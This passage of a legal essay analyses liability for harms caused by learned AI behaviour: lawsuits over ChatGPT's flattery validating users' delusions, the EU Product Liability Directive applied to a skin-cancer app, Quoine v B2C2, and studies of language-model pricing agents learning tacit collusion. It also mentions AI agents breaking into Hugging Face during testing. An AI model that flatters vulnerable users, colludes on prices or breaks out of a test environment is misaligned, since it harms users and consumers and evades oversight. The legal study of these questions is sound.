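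That period includes the few days when the overly flattering version was in use, but plaintiffs injured months later will have to show that the restored version was also too flattering, or rely on the other features. Whether OpenAI chose the flattery deliberately is also disputable, but this may not matter much under the risk-utility test. If different feedback would have produced a safer model at reasonable cost, the plaintiffs can win even if nobody wanted a flattering one.

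OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and its filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", as the National Law Review notes. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that had already brought a dozen suits with other lawyers, filed four more on 14 October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. No published ruling on whether ChatGPT is a defective product had been found by early December 2026.

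In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued in state court, in one of the twelve coordinated cases, alleging that OpenAI had distributed "a defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). His estate brought a related suit in federal court. Its lawyers, Hagens Berman, say in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that ChatGPT's design and response patterns worsened his mental illness and failed to guide him towards professional help.

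OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that suit in favour of the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would settle all the federal claims, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His decision allows both cases to proceed at the same time but does not approve the claims. Mealey's *Colorado River Doesn’t Require Abstention In OpenAI Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) lists the federal claims as negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition.

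When the mother's estate sued, OpenAI said it was continuing to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise signs of distress. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), plaintiffs in California courts have been able to use changes a manufacturer made after an injury to support a strict liability claim, though not to prove negligence. A retrained model that handles delusions better would suggest that a safer design was possible, although OpenAI could answer that nobody knew how to train such a model in early 2025. Federal courts generally exclude later changes as proof of a defect or negligence, so the two estates might not be able to use the same evidence.

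### The states' suits

State attorneys general have mostly avoided the question of defect by suing over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. In an unusually direct account of training, the state alleges that ChatGPT first learned through supervised learning and reinforcement learning from human trainers, and that OpenAI has since used people's conversations, by default, to make it better at imitating a human. Florida relies mainly on its consumer protection statute and public nuisance law, though according to PPC Land the complaint's ten counts include strict liability and negligence.

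The eight suits of 14 October 2026 came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about a product that encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice.

Learned behaviour appears in these suits as evidence. The states allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to manipulate users and keep them talking. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the allegation as engineering ChatGPT to be agreeable to win trust. To prove deception, a state can compare OpenAI's promises with what the model did. The state doesn't have to propose a safer design or explain how training produced the flattery, and it generally doesn't matter whether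 ChatGPT is a product or a service. Manipulation is harder to prove, because the states would have to show that OpenAI wanted the flattery, or at least knew of it and kept it.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also asked for rules for the whole industry rather than one company. As with the private suits, no court is known to have ruled on the merits of the October claims by early December.

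### Who made the output?

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, which is a serious defence because strict liability covers products. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California state judge decided that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state looked at each feature separately and let some product claims continue. Part of the difficulty is that courts do not usually treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a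 product.

The skin classifier is closer to the chart because it has one technical job and nobody uses it to learn its author's opinions. A chatbot can resemble either, depending on whether it is calculating a dose or discussing philosophy.

The free speech defence depends more directly on who made the output. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett thought a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove a particular view, but she asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a language model decides what counts as hateful. On this reasoning, the less a developer chose the model's words, the weaker its claim that they are its speech.

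To get around this, the defendants in *Garcia* relied on their users' right to receive speech. Conway allowed this, although she wanted a better explanation of why words strung together by a model were speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. A reader may have an interest in hearing ideas whoever or whatever wrote them, so the issue deserves a fuller answer than she gave at that early stage.

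The defence has also come up in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 a victim's widow argued that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

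Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for publishing information that somebody else provided. A service loses this protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A search engine that displays a stranger's web page is clearly protected. A chatbot that composes a new answer probably isn't, even though it learned from strangers' pages, because those strangers didn't write the answer. It is less clear whether a chatbot is protected when it repeats a web page word for word.

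These defences can conflict when a developer uses them together. To get the protection of Section 230, the developer must say that others provided the words. If it also claims the output as its own speech, it comes close to admitting that it provided them itself. If it says that nobody chose the words, it weakens its claim to be the speaker without making anyone else the author. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, but a judge is likely to notice the conflict.

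### Did the Tesla jury trace a learned error?

No chatbot case has produced a verdict on these questions, so the closest guide is a case about a car crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images, so a learned error might have contributed to the crash.

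Before the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge rejected the manufacturing defect claim but let the claims about design and warnings proceed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention more closely, and been clearer about what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator.

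In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury found fault without tracing a learned error, but the plaintiffs' case didn't depend on one. They mainly complained about limits, monitoring and warnings, which people at Tesla had chosen. The verdict therefore suggests that a plaintiff can win by challenging people's decisions about how a model is used, but it is weak evidence that juries will treat a learned behaviour itself as a defect. The melanoma patient could similarly argue that the app should have rejected photographs unlike those in its training data, or told her that it could not judge them.

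This is harder for someone harmed by a flattering chatbot. A car can check a map to see whether it is on a motorway. OpenAI could limit the length of conversations or interrupt those that mention suicide, but flattery can do damage in a short conversation about almost anything, and preventing that would probably require changing the training.

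## How do the European Union's new rules treat products that learn?

European legislators have mostly settled whether software is a product, a question American courts are still deciding for apps and chatbots. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to pay for injuries caused by a defect in it, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive replaces one from 1985 and works through national laws, which the 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026.

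The new rules apply to products that a firm places on the market, meaning first supplies in the Union, after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) sets out the correction, which the Union published in May 2026.

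### Which software counts?

Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but aren't binding, counts AI systems as software, whether they run on the user's device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. A patient who uploads a photograph of a mole to a website therefore has the same kind of claim as one whose doctor used a dermatoscope with the classifier built in. In England, only the second patient could probably rely on strict liability.

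Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line in *Krone* (2021), where a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong answer about medicine is the same kind of bad advice. The injured user could reply that a chatbot produces its answer by running software, while a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote. The user seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided the point. The skin classifier is an easier case because its only function is to make a diagnosis.

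The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. But if a firm builds its cancer tool on a free network that volunteers published, the firm is liable for defects in the network as well as in the rest of the tool.

### Behaviour that nobody expected

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient doesn't have to propose a safer design, though she would under the American *Restatement*. A court must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. An app for catching cancers early is arguably similar, but one missed cancer would not prove a defect.

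Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect, and a recital can't remove that requirement, so the manufacturer isn't liable for every harm that such behaviour causes. The recital more plausibly means that a manufacturer can't use the unpredictability of its own design as an excuse. On that reading, it has much the same effect as California's section 1714.46, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

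The ruler rule is a simple case because training had fixed this defect in the weights before the developer sold the app, so learning after the sale did not cause it.

Suppose instead that the tool keeps training on doctors' ratings, and by the summer of 2027 it has learned to classify a rare type of melanoma as benign. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that is within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to send updates, so a developer that can still update the tool is liable for what the tool learns from doctors. If some doctors gave false ratings on purpose, Article 13 prevents the developer from using this to reduce what it owes the patient.

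The developer's control may end if a hospital runs its own, disconnected copy of the tool. The developer could then argue that the defect arose later. The patient's best answer is that the tool was already defective when it was sold, because its design let it drift towards dangerous behaviour with nothing to stop it.

Learning can also affect which law applies. Under recital 40, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly supplied at the time of the change. A tool first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive after heavy retraining in 2027, though Article 2 doesn't expressly provide for this. The change also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

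### When another firm retrains the system

Article 8(2) treats a firm as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4 if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. Recital 39 presents similar conditions as alternatives, but the article should prevail.

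This rule makes little difference to the firm that turned a medical image model into a skin-cancer tool, because the firm sells the tool under its own name and is a manufacturer anyway. The rule could matter more to a hospital that buys the tool and retrains it on its own patients' data. Public funding probably wouldn't exempt the hospital, since recital 26 includes products manufactured for publicly funded services.

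A hospital in that position could try to prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This defence suits a refurbished machine that keeps its original motor. Retraining may shift weights throughout a network, so it's unclear what an unaffected part would be. The hospital could run the patient's photograph through the version it bought. If that version also answers "benign", the hospital has a good argument in substance, but a court would have to accept that a behaviour present before the retraining can count as an unaffected "part".

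The original developer stays responsible if it authorised the retraining, because Article 4 then treats the modification as within its control. Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another firm's component merely by making it technically possible. The recital doesn't mention modifications, but if a court applied the same reasoning to retraining, a developer that publishes its weights and says nothing more might not be treated as having consented. Selling retraining as a service clearly goes beyond making it technically possible.

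### Getting the evidence

The patient must prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, she can first ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Her request must include enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. These could include the photograph, the app's answer and the later biopsy. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

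According to recital 42, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. If the developer recorded which test photographs contained rulers, a court could probably order it to tabulate the missed melanomas in photographs with and without rulers. Training fifty new networks goes well beyond compiling evidence, so the patient's expert would probably have to do that with the disclosed data and code.

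These powers would change practice in countries where parties traditionally disclose little. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents. But recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the labelling firm is the only one that kept the old guidelines and the patient hasn't sued that firm, the directive may not help her get them.

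Article 10 then lets a court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | The app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The app was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The app was defective |
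| The app was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last row, which is Article 10(4), will probably matter most for learned behaviour.

### The melanoma patient under Article 10(4)

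Suppose a patient in Germany downloads the skin app in February 2027 and photographs her mole at home without a ruler. The app classifies the mole as benign, and she starts treatment for melanoma a year late. She sues, and the developer discloses its training data, code and test results. Article 10(4) applies only if the difficulty of proof remains after disclosure.

She first tries to prove the defect. When her expert digitally adds a ruler to the photograph, the app's answer changes to "malignant". The disclosed training data contain many more rulers beside cancers than beside harmless moles. These findings, together with the app's poor detection rate on other photographs without rulers, may prove the defect without a presumption. She would then need a presumption only for causation.

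The presumption for typical damage may not help her, even though a late diagnosis is what one would expect from an app that misses cancers. Recital 47 bases the presumption mainly on similar cases, and courts may have none involving rulers. Classifiers that are not defective also miss melanomas. She therefore turns to Article 10(4).

The claimant next argues that causation is excessively difficult to prove. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the sources of technical complexity, along with any causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to give arguments for the difficulty, but she doesn't have to prove it or explain how the network works. The developer may reply that the difficulty isn't excessive because retraining a network with 3.2 million weights takes little computation. That argument is reasonable for a small classifier but weak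 for a large chatbot. Methods that need less computation to trace behaviour to training data could therefore make this presumption harder to obtain.

Finally, she must show that the defect is a likely cause of her injury. Her expert trains fifty networks with the rulers cropped out, and 32 of them detect the melanoma. Of another fifty trained with the rulers left in, only nine detect it. Careful training would therefore have given her about a 64% chance of a correct answer. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, and a 64% chance is well below that standard. It is probably enough under Article 10(4), in which case the court must presume that the defect caused her injury.

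The developer could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that her cancer had spread so far by February that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

The benefit depends on the country. The directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more likely than not, an Irish patient would gain little, because Irish civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities. Reed Smith report that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". This could help claimants there, but the directive generally bars states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether such wording is allowed.

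The rule can also favour claimants more than it first appears to. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that an app was defective and, if it was, 60% likely that the defect caused the injury. Each is likely, so the court could presume both, yet the chance that a defect caused the injury is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Manufacturers can fairly object to paying in such a case. Recital 48 justifies the lighter burden on the ground that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person. That is a good reason to make them explain the product, but a less convincing reason to lighten the claimant's burden when they have disclosed everything and still don't know why the network erred.

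### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

A developer can also escape liability under Article 11(1)(e) by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not yet allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the manufacturer's own knowledge. The defence therefore fails for the ruler rule, because Narla and colleagues reported in 2018 that a skin classifier had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

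Newer failures are harder to classify. Specialists were surprised that training on insecure code could make a model praise dictators. Their surprise helps a developer accused of negligence, but it helps much less under Article 11, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Asking the retrained model a few general questions would have had a good chance of revealing the problem.

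This reasoning would almost eliminate the defence for trained systems, because one can always discover a bad output by trying the right input. A court might avoid that result by asking whether existing knowledge gave anybody a reason to try that input. The text doesn't settle which approach is right, and the answer will largely determine how strict the new liability is.

The relevant date can also move, because the defence takes account of what was known while the product was within the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a new failure in 2028 and the developer could still update its 2027 app, it probably can't defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the failure at the time of sale. Member states may also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

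### Is a labelled dataset a component?

The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A model that one firm supplies for another firm's cancer tool is software, so it clearly counts as a component. It is much less clear whether the labelled photographs used to train the model also count. If they do, an injured patient could sue the labelling firm without proving that anyone there was careless.

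Article 4 defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service integrated into or interconnected with a product. A dataset is certainly an intangible item. The labelling firm would cite recitals 13 and 16, under which information and ordinary digital files are not products. But a component may not have to be a product, because recital 36 refers in one situation to a component that "itself is a product", which would be odd if every component were one.

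The word "integrated" is a bigger obstacle for the patient. A neural network learns from the photographs and their labels, but the app she downloads normally contains only the resulting weights. In that respect, the dataset is more like the mould for a plastic part than the plastic itself. The patient has a strong case if the classifier instead compares each new photograph with stored ones, because the labelled examples are then inside the finished product and it uses them every time. For an ordinary neural network, the labelling firm seems to have the better argument, though a court could disagree if it cared more about the directive's purpose than about the word.

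If the dataset counted as a component, the patient would have to show that the dataset as a whole made the app defective, but wouldn't need to identify a decisive label. This would help if, for example, four wrong labels together produced the wrong answer and correcting just one of them would not have changed it.

The labelling firm would still have a defence if the defect came from the developer's instructions, for example if its labellers had followed the developer's six-millimetre rule. The defence would not cover a firm whose labellers ignored correct guidelines.

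The patient can sue the developer whatever the status of datasets, and the developer's terms of use can't exclude her claim. If the developer is outside the Union, she can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative there. The status of datasets therefore matters most when those firms can't pay.

### The AI Act's rules on data and labels

Labels can also help to prove a defect through the AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the preparation of training data properly, expressly including annotation and labelling. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

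The six-millimetre rule could breach the Act's requirement to manage labelling properly. The rulers could also put the developer in breach, but for a different reason: photographs from a clinic's archive can represent home photographs badly even when every label is correct. A few wrong labels in a large collection would not be a breach, since the Act doesn't demand perfection.

If the patient proves a breach, she can rely on the presumption that a product that breaks mandatory safety rules is defective. She must also show that the rule was meant to protect people from the kind of damage she suffered. That should be possible, because accurate training data help a medical system avoid dangerous mistakes. She apparently wouldn't have to trace the wrong answer to the bad labels for the defect to be presumed. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the app was as safe as people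 could expect despite the breach.

She may have to wait for this help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, now runs as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
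| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans added by the omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's timetable lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management.

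Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, so the last date probably applies to the skin classifier. If so, for almost 20 months after the Product Liability Directive starts to apply, a patient can't use a breach of the data rules to have a defect presumed. In the meantime, the patient could rely on a breach of the existing safety rules for medical devices, which require manufacturers to show clinical evidence that a device works. Even once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, it generally exempts those that were already on the market, unless their design later changes significantly.

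### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include medically recognised psychological injury, which could matter to users harmed by flattering chatbots. Some of the cases described earlier would fall outside it even if they had happened under the new rules:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's melanoma progresses because treatment starts late | Yes, as personal injury |
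| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness, and a doctor confirms it | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| An agent permanently deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data are for professional use |
| An agent commits its user to a 24,000-franc sponsorship | No, because the loss is purely economic |
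| AI agents break into Hugging Face during testing | No, because the victim is a company |

The exclusion of purely economic loss will matter more as people let agents spend money for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a firm is strictly liable when its branded agent injures someone, but not when the agent loses money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by their own AI agents. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves either. A patient with darker skin could claim if an app missed her cancer, but not merely because the app was less accurate for people with darker skin.

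A claim in the Hugging Face case would face a second obstacle, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test may never have been supplied or used commercially, so even a private individual whose files it destroyed might have no claim under the directive.

A hospital that merely uses a defective tool isn't a manufacturer, so a patient has to sue it under national law. Claims for economic loss and claims by companies also fall under national law. In most countries, these claimants usually have to prove fault.

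### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 to help with such claims. A draft text from the Council of the EU describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of duty if the firms refused. It would not have created strict liability or changed what counts as fault.

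The proposal also included a presumption of causation. If the patient proved that a hospital had carelessly ignored an instruction not to use home photographs, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the tool's answer, the court could have presumed that it did. She would still have had to prove that the answer delayed her treatment. The presumption would have spared her the retraining experiment, which is hard for a patient to do, and the hospital may be unable to do it either.

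The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for an act that also covers testing and development, which would address the Hugging Face problem. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the Union already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

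Kokalari's reply leaves out compensation. The Act lets regulators fine a developer, but it doesn't give an injured person damages. A better argument against a new law is that the Product Liability Directive already covers the most serious injuries and no court has yet had a chance to apply it. But that doesn't help people who lose money or who need to sue a deployer. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain, with Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission stands by the withdrawal for now.

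### Which countries have passed their laws?

By late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the rules into national law. Another twelve member states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed that week. The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden will be slightly late, as a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag (2026), in *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

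Austria is further behind. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, its government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delay matters to an Austrian patient because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but the current statute defines a product as a tangible thing, which is hard to apply to a downloaded app. If her claim against the developer fails for that reason, she may be able to sue the Austrian state instead, because since *Francovich* (1991) a member state can be liable to people who lose out when it doesn't put a directive into national law on time.

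## What happens when liability depends on intention or knowledge?

A patient can win under the Product Liability Directive without proving what anyone at the developer meant or knew, but some other claims require such proof. Firms that charge the same high price usually break competition law only if they agreed to do so. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A court can examine what someone intended or knew when they wrote the rule behind a program's output, but there may be no such intention or knowledge to examine if training produced the rule.

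### A trade at 250 times the market price

The leading judgment on whose knowledge counts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that placed orders automatically. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing new orders, and the exchange's order book thinned out over the next few days. On 19 April Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

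B2C2 offered the best price. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of its software, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when there were too few orders to calculate a price from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

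Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But computers had made these contracts overnight, and no human on either side knew about them until later. In 2019 the trial judge looked at what Boonen knew and intended when he wrote the software. On appeal, four of the five judges agreed with this approach, but also counted anything he learned between then and the trades. They considered whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the defence failed. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, rather than about a term of the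 contract.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He would have considered what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." B2C2 had shown its own view at 6.15 the morning after the trades, when Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

### If the software had learned its price

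The majority relied on the fact that Boonen's program was deterministic, by which they meant both that it always gave the same output for the same input and that it did only what its programmer had told it to do. A trained network can be just as consistent, but no programmer chose its answers. Examining what a programmer knew or intended is useful only if the programmer chose the response.

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a trading agent by rewarding it for profit in simulated markets that occasionally broke down. The agent might learn to place absurd offers and wait for a breakdown. That strategy makes money only from other people's mistakes, yet the agent's developer might never have thought about breakdowns. If a court looked only at the developer's knowledge, B2C2 would keep the money.

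The trial judge left this case open and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the problem of whose mental state counts.

The majority's approach would still cover some firms, because it counts what the person running the algorithm learns before the contract is made. If B2C2's staff had noticed the absurd offers, understood why they worked and left the agent running, they would have had the necessary knowledge. A firm might therefore prefer not to check, but the Singapore Court of Appeal treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. The hard case is therefore a firm that honestly never checked.

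Mance's test would solve that case, since it doesn't depend on what anyone thought beforehand. He based it on equity, a body of rules that lets judges undo some otherwise valid contracts. The majority noted that English authorities, on balance, suggest that judges can't use equity to undo a contract for a unilateral mistake. An English court would therefore have to change more of the law than a Singaporean one to adopt his test.

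### High prices without an agreement

Two shops can keep prices high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose each earns $60 a day at competitive prices and $100 a day if both charge more. A shop that undercuts the other earns $150 for one day, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both go back to earning $60. Undercutting gains $50 once and loses $40 on every later day, so a patient shop keeps its price high.

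Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that algorithms can learn to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. The researchers used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. They rewarded each competing program only for its own profits.

Learning to collude took about a million rounds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that petrol stations in Germany change prices about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years, though the paper also describes more advanced algorithms that sometimes learn to collude much faster. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning, and cites a study in which collusion broke down when the programs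 moved from their training environment to the market.

Language models don't need that long training period, because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told each of two competing agents in plain words to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

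Small changes in wording affected the agents' prices, which were higher when the instructions repeated the focus on long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. When the researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run that advised avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. In an August 2026 update, they found similar results with GPT-5.2. They could not establish what in the models' training had made them avoid price wars, and a claimant trying to blame a particular part of the training data would face the same problem.

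Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well such collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and told some agents to care about long-term profit and others only about immediate profit:

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted one | 10% |
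| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion is most likely where a few similar sellers use similar agents. But mixing algorithms is not a reliable safeguard, since Fish and colleagues still found high prices when firms used different pricing agents. High prices alone don't prove collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes algorithms that merely price above the competitive level from those whose joint behaviour keeps prices there.

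Even clear proof of learned collusion might not establish a breach of the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on price-fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and courts have long allowed competitors to watch and follow each other's prices. European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", but these normally require some contact between the firms. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking platform sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless, for example, they had publicly distanced themselves from it. Two shops with separate pricing agents may have received no message that could support such a presumption.

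Knowledge isn't enough here, though it might have been in *Quoine*. A shop owner can discover that the agent has stopped competing and leave it running without agreeing to anything with the rival. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned firms in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That is sensible advice for a firm that wants to avoid an investigation, but prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement.

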